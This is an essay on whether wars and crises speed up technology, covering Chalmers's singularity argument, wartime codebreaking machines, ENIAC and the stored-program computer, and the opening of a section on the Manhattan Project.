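# Wars and Crises as Accelerants of Computing and AI Development

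## What it means for a crisis to speed up or slow down a technology

Wars, pandemics and depressions change who pays for research, who does it and what they hope to get from it. Economic historians have argued for about a century over whether such crises speed up or slow down new technology, and the same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). One side cites ENIAC, the electronic computer the US Army funded during the Second World War, and the atomic bomb, which the United States built in about three years. The other side cites wrecked laboratories, scientists who lost touch with colleagues abroad and work that nobody resumed.

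The economist Vernon Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, traces the debate to Werner Sombart, who argued in 1913 that war and the preparation for war gave Western Europe the institutions of capitalism. John Nef replied in 1950 that careful history does not support the link, because wartime governments buy weapons intensively but draw on science accumulated earlier. Ruttan at first agreed with Nef, and wrote his own book "with considerable reluctance" after noticing how many of the technologies in his earlier work had been developed under military contracts. The economist Tyler Cowen has since credited the American desire to beat the Axis powers, and later to win the Cold War, with helping to advance nuclear power, the computer and the modern aircraft. The innovation foundation Nesta, in *War*, quotes that claim to dispute it. John Quiggin, in Crooked Timber's *War and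 technological progress* (2015), objects that such claims leave out opportunity cost, meaning what the same scientists and money would have produced without the war.

Whether a given war comes before *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) depends partly on whose definition of AGI one uses. The term means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, but there is no agreed test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, splits that into ten cognitive domains, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition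 or a threshold.

*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of a scientific review. An AI programme on that scale needs skilled people and a steady supply of advanced chips, and a war can affect both.

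An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems design better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also starts from AI systems that can design and build more capable ones.

### Chalmers's argument and its exception for disasters

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the case for an intelligence explosion in numbered premises, which makes it easy to see where a war would affect the argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

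1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he made these limits loose on purpose. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

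For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine which people will learn to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. For premise 2, he expects that whatever method produces AI can be improved, as nearly all software can. The intelligence explosion depends on premise 3, which needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point. Critics have focused on this premise, and Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions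 behind it lack support.

Chalmers defines a *defeater* as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He reasons that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Defeaters can therefore be motivational (people lose interest or decide to forbid the research) or situational (disasters or a shortage of resources). He writes that a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, and he cannot rule out that global warfare would end technological progress altogether before AI arrives. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might finish humanity first, Chalmers replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not" in *The Singularity: A Reply* and was content with a conclusion that depends on there being no defeaters.

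In these passages, disaster only delays or prevents AI, and Chalmers has no term for a disaster that brings AI forward. His own distinction allows for one, however, because a war can worsen the circumstances of research while strengthening the motive for it, and he considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. He also reports that cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him the US government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then get it first. He adds that one might expect an arms race, but he does not connect this conversation to his treatment of war as a setback.

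None of this refutes the argument, which concerns only what happens if no defeater intervenes, but it does make the argument a poor guide to timing. If a war delayed or hastened human-level AI by twenty years, the prediction that it will arrive "within centuries" would still be true.

### Four meanings of acceleration

Strictly, a crisis accelerates a technology only if the technology arrives earlier than it would have without the crisis. Arriving during the crisis is not enough. But people who say that a war sped something up may mean that it was invented earlier, that it was adopted faster, that research changed direction, or that the whole economy grew faster. Any of these can happen without the others.

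John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor in December 1947 at Bell Laboratories, whose research programme aimed at better parts for communication systems. In a 2006 lecture that shared its title with his book, Ruttan noted that by 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development, and that as late as 1960 defence and defence-related buyers accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales. On this account, military demand had less effect on when the transistor was invented than on how soon manufacturers learned to make it well and buyers adopted it.

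Nuclear power is the standard example of a change in direction. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a light-water reactor (one cooled by ordinary water) for its first nuclear submarine, and that decision led directly to the choice of reactor for the civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Seven prototype commercial plants with various coolants were running in 1962, but by the middle of the decade the experimenting had stopped and two water-cooled designs had become standard. Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth?* raises the possibility that this history favoured reactors better suited to submarines than to large power stations, and asks whether more countries would use nuclear power today if it had developed more slowly, with more attention to safety and cost. This is a guess, but a coherent one, in which nuclear power arrived earlier and was later adopted less widely.

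Economic growth can lag behind invention by decades. Thomas Edison introduced a commercially successful system for generating and distributing electricity in 1878, but the electrification of factories had no measurable effect on productivity until well into the twentieth century. Between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, the electric utility industry accounted for nearly half of American productivity growth. War can also move invention and economic growth in opposite directions. *The Impact of War on Resource Allocation*, a study of patenting during the American Civil War, found that inventors had stronger incentives to move into military technology, while their financial returns fell and people moved around the country less. The study treats this as a significant misallocation of resources, but a temporary one because the economy recovered quickly.

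### Five things a crisis can change

A crisis affects research by changing the resources it uses and the rules it runs under. For AI, the resources that matter are money, people, equipment and materials, and the exchange of ideas, and the rules that matter are those on risk.

Money is the simplest way for a crisis to speed up a technology. In the late 1940s Boeing's engineers began to consider a jet airliner, but early sales seemed unlikely to justify the development cost. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers in flight solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707.

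A crisis can move skilled people between countries as well as increase their number. After Germany's defeat, the US Army acquired most of the important technical staff of Wernher von Braun's rocket team, and early American work on missiles and satellites depended almost entirely on what that team brought with it. The transfer was a gain for the United States but a loss for Germany.

Equipment and materials include factories, instruments, metals, electricity and, for AI, chips. Military funding can increase their supply. In 1953, for example, the Signal Corps paid for Western Electric to build a big transistor factory in Pennsylvania, as Ruttan recounts. Bombing and blockade reduce the supply.

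The exchange of ideas often suffers even when money is plentiful. Corona, the American spy-satellite programme, was so secret that the head of the CIA, Allen Dulles, had all details passed on by word of mouth for several months. But military buyers can also spread knowledge. Their policy of "second sourcing", or having more than one supplier for a component, helped new firms enter the semiconductor business.

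Rules on risk include laws, safety standards and professional habits about how much to test a technology before using it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the White House pressed for an American satellite, and the Navy's Vanguard team tried to launch one with a new, untested rocket. On December 6, the rocket rose a few feet, buckled and burst into flames.

A single crisis can raise some of these inputs and lower others, and the scarcest one may then limit how fast the technology develops. For example, extra money does little for an AI laboratory if no factory can supply it with chips.

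### What would have happened otherwise

Every claim that a crisis sped up or slowed down a technology compares what happened with a *counterfactual*, the course of events had the crisis not occurred, which nobody can observe. IEEE-USA InSight, an American engineers' magazine, notes that sustained periods of peace have also been fewer than periods of war and usually much shorter, so historians have little to compare with and must speculate about what wartime research money would have achieved in commercial development.

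An appendix to Ruttan's book gives a speculative history of computing in which neither the Second World War nor the Cold War had any effect on commercial technology. The table compares some of its dates with those in his chronology of what actually happened.

| Step | Actual date | Ruttan's imagined date |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of an electronic digital computer by John Atanasoff | 1940 | 1940 |
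| Point-contact transistor | 1947 | 1947 |
| Commercial electronic computer (in fact, the IBM 701) | 1952 | 1960 |
| Planar integrated circuit | 1958 | 1968 |
| Interface message processor, which routes data between computers | 1969 | 1992 |
| Internet browser | 1990 | 2002 |

Only the dates of the later engineering and products change; those of the two earliest inventions stay the same. Ruttan calls the timing "clearly subjective", and the dates deserve no more weight than any subjective estimate. The exercise also removes the war, the Cold War and decades of routine defence purchasing together, so the table cannot show what the war alone did, much less what a future war would do.

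How important military need appears in the history of a technology depends on how far back a study looks. In the 1960s, a US Defense Department study called HINDSIGHT examined the research behind twenty major weapons systems over a twenty-year period and concluded that military need had motivated most of it. Two studies for the National Science Foundation, TRACES and one by the Battelle institute, looked much further back and gave more importance to earlier science unrelated to the military.

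The choice of cases can also skew conclusions about wartime acceleration. Ruttan reasonably takes most of his from the United States, since it led in the technologies he studies, and he picked those technologies because military buyers had played a large part in them. But the United States won the Second World War with its mainland laboratories and factories almost untouched, and the best-known examples of wartime acceleration come largely from winners in that position. Fewer histories cover projects that failed or research that ended when a country lost. A reader who generalizes from the famous cases is therefore relying mostly on evidence from rich countries whose research escaped bombing.

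Some crises threaten a research base, while others destroy it. A research base consists of the trained people, the laboratories, the suppliers and the institutions that pay and teach. A threat gives a government reasons to spend and leaves it the means, which destruction takes away. Germany went through both within a few years. Von Braun's team developed and deployed the V-2 between 1940 and 1944, and by 1945 the team was in American hands. Chalmers's example of nuclear war belongs at the destructive end, and the American experience of the 1940s at the other. Most crises that could plausibly precede AGI, such as a regional war, a pandemic or a long depression, would fall in between and damage some inputs much more than others.

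Some kinds of evidence handle these problems better than others. Case histories are useful for showing how a crisis affected a technology, including who paid for a machine, who wanted it and what engineers did once they had the money, but they are weak evidence of how often crises have such effects. Statistical studies come closer to a real counterfactual because they compare places, firms or fields that a crisis hit hard with others that it hit lightly. However, these comparisons miss any effect that reached all of them equally, and patents and productivity are only rough measures of technical progress. The shocks since 2020 have the advantage of directly involving AI developers and chips, but they overlapped with one another and with a boom in AI investment, which makes it hard to attribute any change to a single cause.

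There is less evidence about how a crisis would affect AGI development. Forecasts record what informed people expect a catastrophe to do, but they do not test the assumptions behind those expectations, such as that war causes delay. Formal models of rival developers show which premises lead to haste and which to caution. Whether real governments and companies satisfy those premises is an empirical question. The conduct of governments under military pressure is most directly relevant to rules about risk, though how officials treat present systems may be a poor guide to what they would do in a large war with more powerful systems within reach.

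## Codebreaking machines and ENIAC

People who argue that war speeds up technology often begin with the electronic computer, which is a good test case because the pre-war record is unusually full. By December 1941, when the United States entered the war, engineers in several places had built calculators from telephone relays, and a few had made electronic circuits do arithmetic, but nobody had built a large electronic machine. Over the next four years, Britain and the United States paid for several. The war effort also shut down some of the earlier projects, and one of the new machines stayed secret for about thirty years.

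### Computing before the war

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing, working on a problem in logic, described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols by following a table of rules. He showed that a single such machine could imitate any other, given the other's table. Flamm (1988), in *Military Roots*, a chapter on the armed forces and early computing, points out that Turing's machine handled any kind of symbol, not only numbers. The idea owed nothing to the war, but Turing's paper was mathematical and gave little help to anyone who wanted to build a machine.

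Early computer builders mostly used relays, switches that an electric current opens and closes. In Berlin, the engineer Konrad Zuse built calculators at home. Working alone, outside any large institution, he lacked access to electronic parts and other people's know-how. His Z3, finished in 1941, used more than 2,000 second-hand telephone relays, stored 64 numbers and took four seconds to multiply two numbers, according to *A Brief History of Electrical Technology*. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, George Stibitz built a series of relay calculators in the late 1930s that stored numbers in binary form. Howard Aiken of Harvard designed a much larger machine, the Mark I, which IBM engineered and at first paid for. The Navy took it over during the war, and IBM and Harvard completed it in 1944.

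Relays are slow because their metal contacts take time to move. Valves, which Americans call vacuum tubes, have no moving contacts and switch thousands of times faster. The physicist Charles Wynn-Williams had used gas-filled valves to count nuclear particles in the early 1930s, and *The Electronic Computers, Part 4* (2017) treats his counter as the common origin of three machines that were otherwise developed independently: Colossus, ENIAC and an earlier machine at Iowa State. In 1938 National Cash Register (NCR), an office-machine company, assigned the engineers Joseph Desch and Robert Mumma to work on electronic arithmetic, and they had a prototype calculator by 1940. NCR also paid for a parallel project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which tested circuits but never completed a machine. IBM had its own small project.

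John Atanasoff's project at Iowa State is the best known of these. He conceived an electronic digital computer in 1937, demonstrated a small prototype in 1940 and went on to a larger machine for solving systems of linear equations. John Mauchly, a physicist who taught at a small Pennsylvania college, went to see it in the summer of 1941. Mauchly wanted to build an electronic calculator too, but his college gave him no support and he would have had to buy the parts himself. *The Electronic Computers, Part 3* (2017) explains that a tube typically cost $4 and that storing one binary digit took two. Atanasoff told Mauchly that he had done it for less than $2 a digit. He stored his numbers as charges on capacitors, which were far cheaper than tubes.

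Some of this pre-war research was military. The US War Department funded much of MIT's work on differential analysers, mechanical machines for solving equations, and in the 1930s a small secret group at MIT developed a codebreaking machine for the Navy. The pre-war pace of computing therefore reflects modest military funding, some of which would probably have continued without the war.

### How the bombe used a guess

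Germany protected much of its military radio traffic with Enigma, a portable cipher machine. Each key press sent a current through a plugboard, three rotating wheels and back again to light the lamp of the enciphered letter. At least one wheel moved with every key press, so the same letter kept coming out differently. Each day the operators changed which wheels they used, the wheels' order and positions, and the pairs of letters the plugboard swapped. The plugboard alone allowed about 150 trillion arrangements, far too many to try.

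The *bombe*, an electromechanical machine, avoided trying them. Turing and his colleague Gordon Welchman developed it from earlier Polish ideas at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. It worked from a guess.

1. Codebreakers guessed a stretch of the original German, which they called a crib. Routine phrases such as those in weather reports were the best source.
2. They slid the crib along the enciphered text. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so they could discard any alignment in which the same letter stood in both lines.
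3. Each remaining pair of letters gave a link. If the fifth letter of the crib was A and the fifth letter of the cipher text was T, then the wheels in their fifth position had to connect A's plugboard partner to T's. The codebreakers drew the links as a diagram and looked for loops, such as A to T, T to R and R back to A.
4. Operators wired the bombe to match the diagram. It contained many sets of drums, each copying the wheels of one Enigma, and the operators set each one ahead of the start by the right number of steps for its place in the crib.
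5. A motor drove the drums through all 17,576 positions (26 × 26 × 26) for one choice of wheels. At each position the circuits in effect assumed a plugboard partner for one letter, and current flowed round the loops to everything that followed from the assumption. If the position was wrong, the results nearly always contradicted one another, with A needing several partners at once.
6. When the results were consistent, the machine stopped. Many stops were coincidences, so people had to check each one before anybody tried the setting on a message.

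The bombe searched for Enigma wheel positions, using logical contradictions to rule out plugboard settings, and did no arithmetic. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) reports that its makers, the British Tabulating Machine Company, delivered the first prototype in May 1940. Turing reportedly said that ten machines would be enough to keep Enigma broken, but the work eventually took hundreds of machines and thousands of people.

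The bombe mattered to electronic computing mainly because of its limits. In early 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to its Enigmas, which multiplied the work by 26 in Flamm's account and by about fifty in Haigh and Priestley's. Bletchley Park could no longer read the U-boat traffic in the Atlantic, and Flamm thinks this made officials willing to pay for experiments with untried methods. Wynn-Williams designed a drum that spun 3,000 times a minute, with electronics to read it. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, joined the effort by March to automate the checking of stops. Neither the drum nor Wynn-Williams's first unit for reading it worked on schedule, and the two men quarrelled for months over whose electronics to use. Still, the effort had brought electronic engineers and codebreakers together in one organisation.

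### What Colossus counted

The German army's high command used a different cipher for its most important messages. A teleprinter turned each character into five binary signals, and an attachment made by the Lorenz company added a second stream of signals before transmission. The attachment added without carrying, so 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Five "chi" wheels supplied one part of the added stream and moved with every character. Five "psi" wheels supplied the other part and moved irregularly, and two more wheels controlled when they moved.

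In late 1942 the mathematician Bill Tutte found a weakness in this design. He looked at the changes between successive characters, which mathematicians write with a Δ, and not at the characters themselves. Whenever the psi wheels stood still, their contribution to the change was zero. German text also had its own regularities, such as doubled letters. Together these effects meant that, for the message Z and the first two chi wheels, the sum

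ΔZ₁ + ΔZ₂ + Δχ₁ + Δχ₂

came out as 0 noticeably more than half the time if the wheels were in the right starting positions. With the wrong positions it came out as 0 about half the time, as in a coin toss.

The codebreakers could then find the right positions by counting. The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 1,271 pairs to test, compared with about 22 million combinations for all five chi wheels. If the right pair gave 0 in 55% of cases, it would give about 2,750 zeros in a message of 5,000 characters. Wrong pairs would give about 2,500 and rarely differ from that by more than 100. Once the codebreakers had the first two wheels, similar counts gave them the other three. But the counting was far too laborious to do by hand every day.

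A Bletchley Park group under Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, first tried a machine called Heath Robinson, which compared two loops of paper tape, one holding the message and the other the wheel patterns. The tapes broke and drifted out of step. Flowers's Colossus generated the wheel patterns electronically, so only the message tape had to move. It ran at up to 5,000 characters a second. At that speed, 1,271 passes through a 5,000-character message take about 21 minutes, which agrees with Haigh and Priestley's statement that the job took less than an hour. By late 1944 the codebreakers also used Colossus to work out the patterns on the chi wheels, which they needed before they could search for starting positions. Colossus did not turn messages into readable German. In the workflow that Priestley and Haigh (2019) reconstructed in *Colossus*, another machine then removed the chi wheels'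 contribution, and staff usually worked out the psi wheels by hand.

The first Colossus had about 1,500 valves. Flowers's team tested it in December 1943, and codebreakers began using it in February 1944, according to *Colossus Origins and Originators*. A second version had 2,400 valves and 800 relays, and ten machines were running by the end of the war.

Haigh and Priestley show that Flowers's work on the first machine had official support, contrary to popular accounts in which he paid for it himself while sceptical managers looked away. In February 1943 Hastings Ismay, Churchill's chief military adviser, sent the Post Office's chief engineer a note backing the work on behalf of the Chiefs of Staff. Flowers led a group of about fifty people, which had experimented with electronics in telephone switching before the war. The group had developed its skills in peacetime telephone engineering,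 and the war gave it a problem to work on and priority.

Much of the case for wartime acceleration rests on calling Colossus a computer. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *Colossus*, describes it as the first large-scale electronic computer. In 1988 Flamm judged it comparable to ENIAC and thought that in theory it could have performed ordinary calculations. Haigh and Priestley (2018), who had access to documents the British government declassified after Flamm wrote, disagree in *Colossus and Programmability*. Engineers of the 1940s expected a computer to carry out a series of operations, such as additions and multiplications, and to store the results along the way. The only mathematics Colossus did was counting. One wartime user recalled that it could almost, but not quite, have done a multiplication.

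Haigh and Priestley also deny that Colossus was programmable. An operator went through thirteen manual steps, such as loading the tape and plugging in the logical conditions to count. The machine then ran twenty automatic steps in an order fixed by its wiring. A user could change what Colossus counted but could not make it do a fundamentally different job. Flowers (1983), in *Design of Colossus*, claimed that switches and hard-wired units gave it a form of variable programming. Even so, he generally called it a machine or a processor, and said that if he had produced the first computer it was by accident. Haigh and Priestley's reading seems better. Colossus showed that well over a thousand valves could work together reliably, which many engineers doubted, but few people were allowed to know it.

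### ENIAC and the firing tables

ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, grew out of the Army's need for artillery firing tables. These printed tables gave gunners the angle of fire for each range, with corrections for conditions such as wind and temperature. To work out one trajectory, a person divided the shell's flight into short intervals, calculated the air resistance at the current speed and height, updated the speed and position, and repeated this until the shell landed. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, employed women to do this work with desk calculators. According to the National Museum of the United States Army, their job title was "computer", and they could not keep up with demand. A single table took months, and Haigh and Ceruzzi (2021) note that the Army was shipping new guns to Europe without the tables needed to operate them.

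By the usual estimates, a skilled person needed about 20 hours to calculate a trajectory with a 60-second flight, a differential analyser took about 15 minutes, and ENIAC would take about 30 seconds. The differential analyser was also hard to adapt to new work. *The Modern History of Computing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a skilled mechanic using a lead hammer to set up MIT's original machine for each job.

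By then Mauchly was at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School, where he worked with the young engineer J. Presper Eckert. The Army had at first ignored their idea for an electronic calculator because it had another supplier. Desch and Mumma of NCR had already demonstrated working electronic circuits at Aberdeen. Then the Navy took over their laboratory for codebreaking, despite the Army's protests, because it urgently needed to read U-boat traffic again. The Army had to look elsewhere, and Flamm suggests that this may have led indirectly to its funding of ENIAC, a more ambitious machine.

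The Moore School submitted a formal proposal for ENIAC on 8 April 1943, and the Army signed an agreement on 5 June. According to U.S. Army Ordnance, the contract committed $61,700 for six months of research and a report, and nine supplements followed. The Army eventually paid $486,804.22, almost eight times the original commitment. Leading computing experts had advised against the project, but the laboratory, in Flamm's words, quoted by Ruttan, "chose to gamble on an untested technology".

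The finished ENIAC was a general-purpose machine that weighed 30 tons and had about 18,000 valves, more than seven times as many as the larger version of Colossus. Reading each instruction from paper tape would have slowed its calculations, so the designers had electrical pulses trigger one operation after another through a network of wires. Staff prepared a new job by rearranging the wires and setting switches. A unit called the master programmer counted repetitions and moved the machine from one sequence to the next.

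The Army funded ENIAC to meet an urgent wartime need for firing tables, but the machine was finished too late for the war. Although two of its arithmetic units worked in July 1944, the complete machine did its first real job in December 1945, four months after Japan surrendered. Scientists from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos used it to study whether a proposed hydrogen bomb would ignite. They already knew how useful machines could be for their calculations. According to the Nuclear Museum, Los Alamos held a wartime race between IBM punched-card machines and people with desk calculators, in which the people kept pace for about a day and then tired.

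### From ENIAC to the stored program

ENIAC's great weakness was that it had to be rewired for each new problem, which could take days. Its builders recognized this long before they finished the machine, and in the summer of 1944 the Army commissioned a successor, EDVAC. In spring 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann circulated his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* within the group. Earlier machines such as the Harvard Mark I read coded instructions from tape. The *First Draft* described a machine that would keep its instructions in a large electronic memory, in the same form and by the same mechanism as its data. An operator could change jobs just by loading different instructions, which the machine could fetch at electronic speed. Computers have mostly followed this design since.

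Ruttan credits the design to Eckert, Mauchly and the Army's liaison officer, Herman Goldstine, as well as von Neumann. The war did much to bring them together. Von Neumann spent it travelling between military projects, and his concern with the calculations for nuclear weapons drew him to ENIAC. Its team had just learned, through Army-funded work, what was wrong with the machine.

EDVAC did not run until 1952, so its influence came through the report and a 1946 lecture course at the Moore School. In April 1948, following plans by Adele Goldstine and others, the Los Alamos physicist Nick Metropolis finished converting ENIAC to the new style of programming. *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, calls ENIAC the first computer to execute programs written that way. Manchester University's small experimental "Baby" followed in June 1948, and Cambridge's EDSAC in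 May 1949.

### What the war interrupted and hid

Atanasoff abandoned his computer in 1942 to do war work. By the end of that year, MIT and NCR had also dropped their civilian research on electronics. MIT's researchers went to the nuclear programme, and the Navy turned NCR's laboratory into a factory for codebreaking equipment. The laboratory grew from 20 people to 1,100 and reportedly built about 1,200 machines of about 140 types. These were special-purpose machines, not general-purpose computers, but the engineers learned a lot about electronics from building them, and one of them, Ralph Palmer, later steered IBM's change to electronic technology.

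In Germany, a bombing raid destroyed Zuse's Z3, which nobody had ever used for practical work. The only Zuse computer in use during the war was a special-purpose machine that simulated the flight of unmanned flying bombs. It is hard to say how much the Z3's destruction delayed computing in general, since Zuse had little contact with the British and Americans, who would have built electronic machines anyway.

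Of these drawbacks, secrecy is the hardest to measure. After the war the British dismantled most of the Colossus machines, and the people who had worked on them kept quiet until the 1970s, when the computer scientist Brian Randell gathered their recollections and pressed the government to admit that Colossus had existed. *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013) describes the first official release as a single page of information and a few pictures. Copeland has claimed that if the machines had become the centre of a research institute, the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier.

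That is very unlikely. Colossus could not do ordinary arithmetic, so a research institute built around it would have needed a different machine almost at once. Secrecy also did not keep Flowers from a career in computing. Haigh and Priestley find that he cared about electronic telephone exchanges. He stayed at the Post Office when work stalled on a computer he was supposed to build for the National Physical Laboratory, and left when he got a chance to develop his exchanges elsewhere.

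British computing also recovered quickly, because secrecy covered the machines but not the people. After the war, Newman set up a computing laboratory at Manchester and recruited Fred Williams and Tom Kilburn from Britain's wartime radar laboratory. Their computer, the Baby, was running within three years of the war's end. A contributor to a hobbyists' forum makes this argument about secrecy in *Colossus*, and the dates support it. Randell's *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers* likewise traced several post-war British projects to the wartime machines. Anderson (2007) examines the close link between Bletchley Park and Manchester in *Was the Manchester Baby conceived at Bletchley Park?* American naval codebreakers also learned the details of Colossus during the war, through an exchange agreement.

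Secrecy did disadvantage people outside these circles. Maurice Wilkes, who built EDSAC at Cambridge, attended the Moore School lectures to learn about computer design. An engineer at a British firm with no friends from Bletchley Park had no way to know that Britain had been running machines with 2,400 valves since 1944. Governments decided project by project what to keep secret. The EDVAC report also came out of a wartime military project, but it circulated widely and set the pattern for machines in Britain and the United States.

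### How many years the war gained

The steps towards the computer were at very different stages when the United States entered the war.

| Step | State at the end of 1941 | What happened during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of a universal machine | Turing had published it in 1936 | No visible change |
| Relay calculators | Stibitz's and Zuse's worked; Aiken's was in progress | US forces bought larger ones; bombs destroyed the Z3 |
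| Electronic arithmetic | Prototypes at Iowa State and NCR; smaller efforts at MIT and IBM | Iowa State, NCR and MIT gave up their civilian projects |
| Digital machines with over 1,000 valves | None | Colossus ran in 1943; the Moore School built ENIAC by late 1945 |
| Stored-program design | None | Von Neumann circulated the EDVAC report in 1945 |

The last two steps needed sums that only governments were then offering. At the $4 a tube that Mauchly faced in 1941, ENIAC's tubes alone would have cost $72,000, more than the Army's entire first contract. It is unclear who else would have paid. After the war the Navy asked NCR to keep making codebreaking machines, but NCR refused because it wanted to return to its profitable office equipment. As late as 1950, IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., reportedly thought that one machine at the company's New York headquarters could handle all the world's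 important scientific calculations.

That machine is also evidence for the other side. IBM built it in 1947 as a successor to the Harvard Mark I, with both electronic and mechanical parts. By the late 1940s, a large firm was evidently willing to put some electronics into a giant calculator, though it drew on wartime experience in doing so.

The science writer Matt Ridley, quoted in Cafe Hayek (2020), makes the strongest claim that the war made no difference. He says that electronic, digital, programmable and general-purpose devices would "undoubtedly" have existed by 1945 without it, and perhaps sooner, since Zuse, Turing, Mauchly and the others could have met at a conference. He is right that secrecy and separation slowed progress. But "undoubtedly" is far too strong, because in 1941 nobody had a budget for such a machine, and Atanasoff's, the most advanced of the electronic projects, solved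 only one class of problem. John Quiggin argues more carefully in Crooked Timber that the underlying research dated from the 1920s and 1930s, and that the war pushed people to apply it on an industrial scale. His account fits the table well, except that the stored-program design was new.

Historians who have estimated the delay mostly believe it would have been long. According to Ruttan, Flamm thought that the modern computer would probably have appeared without military procurement but that development would have been "far slower". Ruttan also reports the historian Paul Edwards's view that American computing would have fallen behind by at least a decade without the war's money and urgency. Ruttan himself expected an even longer delay, yet his imagined chronology delays the first commercial computer by only eight years. Brauer's *Review article* on Ruttan's book found the research too casual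 to support its conclusions, and the criticism is fair on this point.

Ruttan's estimate also covers much more than the Second World War. His example is a Cold War air-defence project, without which he thinks IBM would have held back from investing. Edwards calls the American armed forces the most important driver of digital computing from the early 1940s to the early 1960s, in a chapter excerpted on a programmer's podcast (The Cache Flush, *The Closed World*, 2023). The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) similarly credits federal money with financing most of the country's early digital computers. Both claims may well be right, but neither isolates the years from 1939 to 1945.

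Haigh, Priestley and Rope focus less on which machine came first than on what each one could do and how people used it. Their work still matters to the counterfactual because it excludes Colossus from the line of general-purpose computers, leaving ENIAC and EDVAC as the main wartime gains.

The war seems to have brought the large electronic calculator forward by a few years rather than a full decade, since several groups had working circuits by 1940 and IBM built its hybrid by 1947. The stored-program computer is different because it needed a fast and fairly cheap electronic memory, and the first ones came out of radar. EDSAC stored numbers as pulses of sound travelling through tubes of mercury, a technique that radar engineers had developed, and Williams adapted a radar-type display tube for the Baby. Eckert and Wilkes both said that their radar work had taught them how to build fast circuits.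 Some of this would have come without the war, because governments had begun to pay for radar research before 1939, but probably with far fewer engineers trained in it.

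## The Manhattan Project and other crash programmes

A *crash programme* is a state-funded effort that spends heavily to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and whose scientists supplied the first real problem run on the ENIAC computer. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, point out that people looking for a wartime model tend to cite the project and overlook the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that started it and dozens of other programmes. The bomb is still the clearest case of a war making a technology arrive sooner.

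The Manhattan Project grew out of peacetime science. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, a process soon called fission. Each split frees more neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's history, puts the first American government spending on fission research at $6,000, in February 1940. The Army took over the work in the summer of 1942, and on 28 December President Roosevelt approved full-scale factories. The first atomic bomb was tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and three weeks later an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima with another.

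The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, compared with a first estimate of about $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its peak year it took 0.4% of national output and 1% of federal spending. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*, it had over 125,000 direct staff at its peak and, because of turnover, about 500,000 in total. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at well over 600,000. Roughly four-fifths of the money was spent on producing fissile material for the bombs, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them.

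### Several routes at once

Uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. More than 99% is uranium-238, which cannot. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by their slight difference in weight. One method used magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, because the lighter ones curve more. Another, gaseous diffusion, pumped uranium gas through barriers with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules pass through a little faster. A third spun the gas in centrifuges. The fourth avoided this separation by using a nuclear reactor to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that chemists could extract. The scientists in charge could not tell which method would prove best, so on 23 May 1942 they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible.

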